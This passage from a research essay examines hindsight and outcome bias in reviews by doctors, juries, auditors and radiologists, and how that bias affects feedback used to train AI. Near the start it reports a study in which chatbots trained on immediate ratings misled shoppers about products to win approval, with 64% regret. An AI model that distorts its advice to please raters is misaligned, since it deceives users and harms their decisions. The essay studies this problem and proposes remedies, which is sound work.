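where $s$ is the true state of affairs, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and $U$ is how well the user's choice turns out. The belief $b$ is what the evaluator thinks after the conversation, and $P$ is the simulator's estimate, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. A chatbot can raise the first value by making the product sound better. It can raise the second only by leading the user to a better choice.

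Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. A language model simulating users provided the training feedback, with 10,000 comparisons for each task. They also recruited 200 people for the shopping task. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten others used one trained on hindsight feedback. A participant's utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

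| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants were equally pleased with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence against immediate ratings, at least where users can't check the advice themselves. The study tested real people, although training used a simulated judge, and the difference in utility is far too large to be due to chance. However, the study covered only ten scenarios from one kind of shopping task.

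The consequences in this experiment differ from the outcomes in the medical vignettes. A buyer who discovers that the television lacks 8K resolution learns a fact that the chatbot had when it gave its advice. Baron and Hershey accepted this sort of evidence as fair, because the outcome reveals what the decision maker knew. A reviewer who has the whole file learns almost nothing about what the decision maker knew when a patient with a risk of 1 in 200 has a heart attack.

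The results of some advice depend partly on luck, so a single simulated outcome can mislead. Suppose one laptop breaks down within a year 5% of the time and another 10% of the time, and an evaluator prefers whichever recommendation ended without a breakdown. The outcomes will differ in 14% of comparisons, and in about a third of those the evaluator will prefer the less reliable laptop. But the simulation produces outcomes for both good and bad recommendations, unlike a hospital review that covers only failures, so over many comparisons the evaluator will still prefer the more reliable laptop more often.

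The shopping study was one-sided in a different way. Participants who bought something learned whether it met their needs, while those who bought nothing learned nothing more. A customer whom the chatbot had talked out of a suitable television would therefore take little off its second rating. The microlender that D'Amour advised likewise never learned which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

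In HealthBench (2025), physicians wrote the criteria for grading a model's answers to medical questions. The grading used no patient outcomes, so a patient's good or bad luck could not affect the grade, but nothing would correct a mistaken belief that the physicians shared. If they wrongly thought a particular scan helped patients with chest pain, a model that recommended it would still earn credit.

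## Which corrections work

Hiding the outcome from reviewers is the correction with the clearest measured effect. Warnings help only in some forms, changes to the reviewer's task have mixed results, and most proposals for correcting the data afterward are untested.

### Instructions to reviewers

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers to ignore the outcome. Hugh and Dekker report that this does not work by itself, and when Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they could not. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, describes several jury instructions that failed. One reminded mock jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways the event might have turned out differently. Another told people to disregard the inventor's solution when judging whether an invention had been obvious.

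Clarkson, Emby and Watt had more success with mock jurors who judged an auditor sued for negligence. In *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (2002), they report that a simple warning about outcome information helped only a little. The outcome effect shrank significantly when the instructions stressed either that the effect was an error of reasoning or that the evaluation was serious.

Conklin quotes two of the instructions. In the weak one, jurors read a definition of hindsight bias and were told that earlier research had found it in jurors' evaluations of auditors. In the stronger one, they also read that jurors knew of later events, such as a deepening recession, that the auditors could not have known about, and that using these events to judge the auditors was "certainly inappropriate and unfair". According to Hugh and Dekker, another effective instruction was for jurors to consider how their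 judgment would affect the auditor's career and personal life.

Merely warning reviewers about a bias therefore fails, but not every form of caution does. A reviewer who learns only that a bias exists may not know what to do about it, or may not accept that the outcome is irrelevant. Few participants in the 2023 replication of Baron and Hershey's heart-surgery study accepted that it was irrelevant, and even they rated the successful decision higher. Persuading every reviewer would probably reduce the effect without removing it.

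Stressing the gravity of the evaluation may lead jurors to think about a ruined career and go easier on any auditor, including a negligent one. Grenier and colleagues found this side effect in most proposed corrections. To show that an instruction corrects a bias, an experimenter has to compare the instructed jurors with people who never learned the outcome.

Conklin's own experiment lacks that comparison. He gave each of 132 people one of two short cases, about a prank that caused an old man's heart attack or a political rally that led to two killings. Half first read instructions warning that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened, and asking them to read the facts as if they did not know the outcome. On average, people estimated a 56.0% chance that the defendant's behavior would cause injury without these instructions and a 41.9% chance with them (*p* = 0.0069).

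Conklin believes earlier instructions failed because people read them after the case, when they were already biased. He may be right, but his experiment doesn't test the timing, because none of his participants got the warning after the case. It also can't show whether the warning made the estimates more accurate. If people who didn't know about the injuries would have answered 42%, the warning removed the bias. If they would have answered 55%, there was hardly any bias to remove, and the warning made people underestimate the danger.

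### Hiding the result

Radiologists have measured the effect of hiding the outcome from reviewers. An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed between two rounds of screening, after a mammogram that was read as normal. Radiologists review that mammogram to decide whether the first reader missed something. They can do this knowing that cancer followed, or without knowing, by reading the old films mixed among normal ones.

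In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists tried both methods on films from Norway's screening program. *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) summarizes a similar Swedish comparison. In *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers* (2006), Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne went further by mixing old films into radiologists' daily work, with altered identifiers to disguise the films' age.

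| Study | Interval cancers | Less informed reviewers | Judged missed | Better informed reviewers | Judged missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 231 | Films mixed with others, result hidden | 19.9% | Result known | 35.9% |
| Stockholm | 59 | Films mixed with others | 12–15% | Interval cancers only | 25–27% |
| Gordon and colleagues | 21 | Films hidden in daily work | 14% | Films mixed, but review announced | 29% |

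In each study, the better informed reviewers judged twice or nearly twice as many cancers to have been missed. Gordon and colleagues' figures compare only three films with six, so they are weak evidence by themselves. But they suggest that reviewers look harder when they know they are taking part in a review, even if they don't know which films came from women with cancer.

The better informed reviewers may have seen real signs of cancer, such as a faint shadow that had gone unnoticed. But the quality of the decision depends on what a competent reader could have seen during ordinary screening, and reviewers who don't know where the tumor was come closer to testing that.

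Reviewers who don't know the result also need to see ordinary cases. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), five radiologists scored 239 old screening examinations without knowing what had followed. At least two of the five marked a finding as "probably benign" or worse in 42.9% of the examinations of women whose cancer appeared at the next screening, and in 47.8% of the examinations of women who were still clear then. Without the second group for comparison, the 42.9% would look like a high rate of missed cancers.

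The same five radiologists then looked at the later images and the laboratory findings. Together they judged that the original readers had missed only 18.7% of the cancers found at the next screening. They reported fewer misses when they knew the result, but the two reviews also used different standards. In the first, a finding that two radiologists thought probably benign was enough to count as a miss, while the second required an obvious finding at the site of the cancer.

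### Why case files are harder to disguise

An image is easier to separate from the outcome than a medical record is. A record may reveal the outcome through a readmission note, a later test or a change in the physician's tone. Even without these clues, the request for a review may reveal that something went wrong. Robinson and Mehta (2021), in *Bias in Radiology Litigation*, point out that lawyers don't send experts the records of unremarkable patients.

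Robinson and Mehta describe three ways to keep an expert witness from knowing which image is disputed. An intermediary can disguise the image as part of the expert's daily work, although hospital security rules generally forbid storing false patient information. Or the intermediary can mix it with similar images and ask the expert either to interpret them all or to say whether the original reports met the standard of care. Robinson and Mehta run a company that sells the last two as services, so their favorable account needs independent support. *Expert Witness Blinding Strategies to Mitigate Bias in Radiology Malpractice Cases* (2014), a literature review, also concludes that suitable concealment can reduce or eliminate many biases. But Robinson and Mehta think concealment is impractical for most other medical records.

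Some legal scholars propose splitting a trial in two, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent before they hear about the injury. Conklin reports that studies have found conflicting results on whether split trials reduce hindsight bias. Jurors can still guess that somebody was hurt, and they may see the plaintiff testify from a wheelchair.

Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*, came fairly close to hiding the outcome in written records. They examined 19 Norwegian hospital births in which a breech baby (positioned bottom or feet first) died, and 29 similar births in which the baby survived. Two obstetricians read the full records. Two others, from different hospitals, read detailed summaries that left out the newborn's condition.

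The second pair also had to predict whether each baby had died. A developer could use such predictions to check whether the summaries leak the outcome, since reviewers who guess far better than the medical facts allow have probably found a clue. But an obstetrician who knew the outcomes wrote the summaries, and may have unintentionally stressed different facts in the fatal cases. All four reviewers then agreed on the final ratings, so the published ratings do not show what the second pair would have concluded alone.

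### Revealing the result in steps

Reviewers can learn the result eventually, as long as they judge the decision first. Forensic scientists have a similar practice called sequential unmasking, in which an examiner records a judgment before seeing more of the case. A fingerprint examiner, for example, describes the print from the crime scene before looking at the suspect's. The examiner can use later information to revise the description, but the record shows what changed and what the examiner had seen by then.

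In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists used the same order, reviewing each screening mammogram before reviewing the one that led to the diagnosis, "to limit hindsight bias". They knew throughout that every woman had developed cancer, so this order hid only where the tumor was and what it looked like. Nobody reviewed the images in the opposite order for comparison, so the study doesn't measure how much the order helped.

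Comparisons of informed and less informed reviewers suggest that the first judgment would be less biased if the reviewer really didn't know the result. But reviewers who expect to learn the result may look for faults more eagerly than they would in ordinary work, as Gordon's radiologists seem to have done when they knew about the review.

### Explicit criteria

The outcome can influence reviewers less when they check a decision against criteria written beforehand. In the study by Bjellmo and colleagues, the reviewers concluded that all 48 hospital births had followed the national guidelines in force at the time. They found departures from the newer 2014 guidelines in 11% of the births that ended in death and 14% of the others, so the deaths did not make them report more departures. But when they judged more freely whether the care had been "suboptimal", they criticized 37% of the fatal births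 and 7% of the others (*p* = 0.020).

Knowledge of the deaths may have influenced the reviewers' freer judgments, or the guidelines may have been too general to catch real faults. In six of the seven criticized fatal cases, the reviewers objected to how staff had responded to an abnormal fetal heart rate, which could well have contributed to the death. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because two of the four reviewers knew the outcomes. A developer who relied only on explicit criteria might get fairer annotations but lose some of the most useful ones.

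A guideline protects less against bias if the reviewer chooses it after learning the result. Hugh and Dekker describe a diabetic patient who needed a below-knee amputation after toe surgery led to an infection. An expert for the patient cited a handbook that said a certain group of bacteria was almost always involved in such infections, and argued that the surgeon should have given an antibiotic against them from the start. Hugh and Dekker reply that those bacteria usually appear only in the later stages, and that the surgeon's first choice of antibiotics was appropriate. One of them had given an expert opinion in the case, so their account is not neutral. Still, a reviewer who knows how an infection developed can easily find a rule that fits its final stage.

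### Reasons the outcome could have been different

Hugh and Dekker think that asking reviewers to consider other possible outcomes works better than urging them to avoid bias. They suggest that an expert reviewing a missed diagnosis should explain why each alternative diagnosis might have been correct. The expert would then have to look for evidence that the physician had to weigh but that reviewers who know the answer tend to neglect.

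The experiments are less consistent than this advice suggests. According to Conklin, mock jurors who ranked the likelihood of alternative outcomes showed less hindsight bias, but the instruction about 20/20 hindsight, which also asked jurors for alternatives, had no effect. Perhaps it matters whether people produce something or only read a request to think. Conklin doubts that courts would let lawyers set jurors a written exercise, but a company that pays annotators to write could assign one.

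Conklin reports, as do Hugh and Dekker, that considering alternatives did not help practicing judges. The study they cite, *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997), tested more than one method, and one brought the judges' ratings back to essentially the level of judges who had read no outcome. Conklin's experiment lacked that comparison. Professionals can therefore correct the bias, though apparently not by considering alternatives.

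### Taking the decision maker's perspective

Supervisors in audit firms may also be able to correct themselves. Brown and Millar (2023), in *A matter of perspective*, studied how supervisors rate a staff auditor who investigates a warning sign and finds no misstatement. Some supervisors first had to think about the staff auditor's experience and challenges and write a few notes, while the rest evaluated the auditor as usual (Mitchael, *A Mile in Their Shoes*).

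The 2019 conference version of *A Matter of Perspective* reports that supervisors who got this prompt gave higher ratings to an auditor who found nothing. They were also equally likely to rate the auditor "above expectations" whether or not the investigation had found a misstatement. By contrast, adding an explanation to the budget file had failed to reduce the same effect.

The timing of the exercise may explain part of its success. In Brown and Millar's study, supervisors wrote their notes before giving any rating. Conklin also placed his warning before the facts. In van Sassen's study, supervisors wrote feedback after scoring a resident, and their second scores showed the same gap as their first. None of these studies compared early and late versions of the same exercise, but putting it first has little downside for developers.

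All the auditors in Brown and Millar's scenario had been properly skeptical, so higher ratings after a fruitless investigation were fairer. If the prompt works by making supervisors more sympathetic, it could also raise the ratings of careless auditors. A developer who used it on annotators would need to include some bad decisions that turned out well and check that annotators still criticized them.

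### Comparing good and bad endings side by side

Reviewers may notice their inconsistency if they see the same decision with both endings. In the case about a physician's choice of surgery, Baron and Hershey's students read both versions, while each person in the replication read only one. The outcome effect was about half as large among the students. The two studies differed in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence.

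Agreement between the two ratings also doesn't make either of them right. A reviewer can wrongly give the same plan 2 out of 5 after both the death and the recovery. Developers would have to invent the second ending, since real patients with the same record and opposite outcomes are rare.

### Correcting the data

The calculation from the Dutch ratings of abdominal pain suggested that the choice of cases can affect critiques as much as any change in the reviewers. But nobody has confirmed this by training one reward model on an ordinary mix of cases and another on failures alone.

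Developers should also record what each annotator knew about the outcome. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* explains why. The HEART score, used for emergency patients with chest pain, depends partly on how suspicious the patient's history sounds, and an assessor who knows that the patient later had a heart attack may rate the same history as more suspicious. The researchers suggest comparing studies that clearly hid the outcome from assessors with those that did not. A developer could compare annotators in the same way, although a difference would be hard to interpret unless the developer had chosen at random which annotators learned the outcome.

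A developer who measures the bias with matched vignettes can also try to subtract it. If $\bar R_{bad}$ is the average score from annotators who read a bad ending and $\bar R_{none}$ the average from those who read none, then

$$\hat b = \bar R_{bad} - \bar R_{none}, \qquad R_{corrected} = R - \hat b$$

for a case that ended badly. If scores typically vary by one point between annotators, 50 annotators in each group would estimate $\hat b$ to within about 0.2 points.

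A single correction for all cases would be crude. In the three Dutch cases that showed an effect, a bad outcome lowered approval by 40 percentage points for the good care of abdominal pain, 22 for the trauma case and 3 for the poor care of chest pain, an average of about 22. Adding 22 points to every case that ended badly would be right for the trauma case, but it would leave approval of the abdominal pain care 18 points too low, at 66%, and make approval of the chest pain care 19 points too high, at 27%. The developer would need separate estimates for good and poor decisions, but the purpose of collecting the scores is to find out which decisions are good.

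Subtracting the whole effect of knowing the outcome can also remove legitimate evidence, because a real death may reveal something the record left out. A correction estimated from invented endings doesn't account for this, since those endings contain no information about what actually happened.

### An annotation procedure

A developer who wants critiques of discharge decisions, like the one about the man with chest pain, can combine several of these corrections. The developer draws cases from all discharges, whatever happened next, and records each case's probability of being selected. A program then cuts off each record at the moment of discharge, and someone who won't annotate the case removes any later remarks the program missed.

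*Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care* offers a partial precedent for cutting the record at the decision. Its reviewers assess hospital care only up to seven days after admission, because the study concerns the period around admission. Cutting at the decision is stricter, since seven days of records can include much of what followed it.

The annotator reads the shortened record, estimates the risk, and lists the alternatives the physician had reason to consider. The annotator then writes a critique, adds any error annotations, and gives a score. Each annotation must cite something that was known, or could have been known, at discharge. The annotator also guesses how the case ended. The system then locks these answers and reveals that the patient died four days later.

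The annotator puts any additions in a separate addendum with its own score. Suppose the first score was 4 and the second is 2, and the annotator writes in the addendum that the physician should have admitted the patient, but cites no finding that justified admission. The developer keeps this text out of the error annotations. If the annotator instead points to a blood test taken too early to rule out a heart attack, that may be a real fault missed on the first reading. Another annotator who doesn't know the ending can check the claim, mixed in with similar questions about other records.

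Moshina and colleagues used a stricter rule in their review of mammograms. Five radiologists who did not know the results had all given the lowest score to both breasts in 53 of 110 examinations that preceded a cancer. The team counted these 53 as correctly read and did not reopen them. This rule prevents reviewers from inventing faults once they know the outcome, but it would also exclude the early blood test if every annotator had overlooked it.

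| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Choose cases whatever their outcome | Calculated from the Dutch ratings, not tested in training |
| Cut the record at the decision | Similar cut in a hospital review protocol, effect unmeasured |
| Write alternatives before scoring | Mixed results with jurors and judges |
| Judge before learning the result | About half as many "missed" verdicts in mammography |
| Guess the ending | Used by Bjellmo and colleagues, value as a check for leaks untested |
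| Add a separate addendum | Similar order used in mammography, benefit of the order unmeasured |
| Subtract an estimated bias | Proposal |

The complete procedure and its use for AI training data are both proposals. The procedure would take more work, because annotators read each case twice and some claims need a further check. It would not replace matched vignettes as a way to measure the outcome effect, since annotators who remember their first score tend to stay close to it.

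### What reviewers lose without the outcome

Outcomes help reviewers find bad decisions. Of the 1,000 decisions in the earlier example, 120 ended badly, and 30 of those were negligent. A hospital that examined those 120 files could find up to 30 negligent decisions, while 120 files chosen at random would contain about 12. The hospital can keep most of this advantage by oversampling failed cases and hiding the endings from the annotators. It then has to weight the cases so that failures don't dominate the reward model's training.

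Other faults can be seen only from what happened afterward. Without learning what the television buyer discovered, an evaluator could not have known that the chatbot's claim was false. The evaluator should give the addendum full weight here, because the chatbot had the correct information when it gave the advice. An evaluator should give it very little weight when a patient dies after a discharge that everyone agrees carried a 1 in 200 risk.

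Withholding the correct answer from annotators would do more harm in mathematics, where a wrong answer is strong evidence of a mistake. Annotators could instead mark the steps once before seeing the correct answer and again afterward. The developer would then know which marks depended on the answer and could have a proof checker or a new annotator examine those steps.

Reviewers also learn less if they never find out what happened. For this reason, the Norwegian mammography study recommends reviewing films both with and without knowledge of the result. A radiologist who reads a film without knowing the result and then sees where the tumor was can learn to recognize a sign that is easy to overlook, and the score for the original reading need not change.
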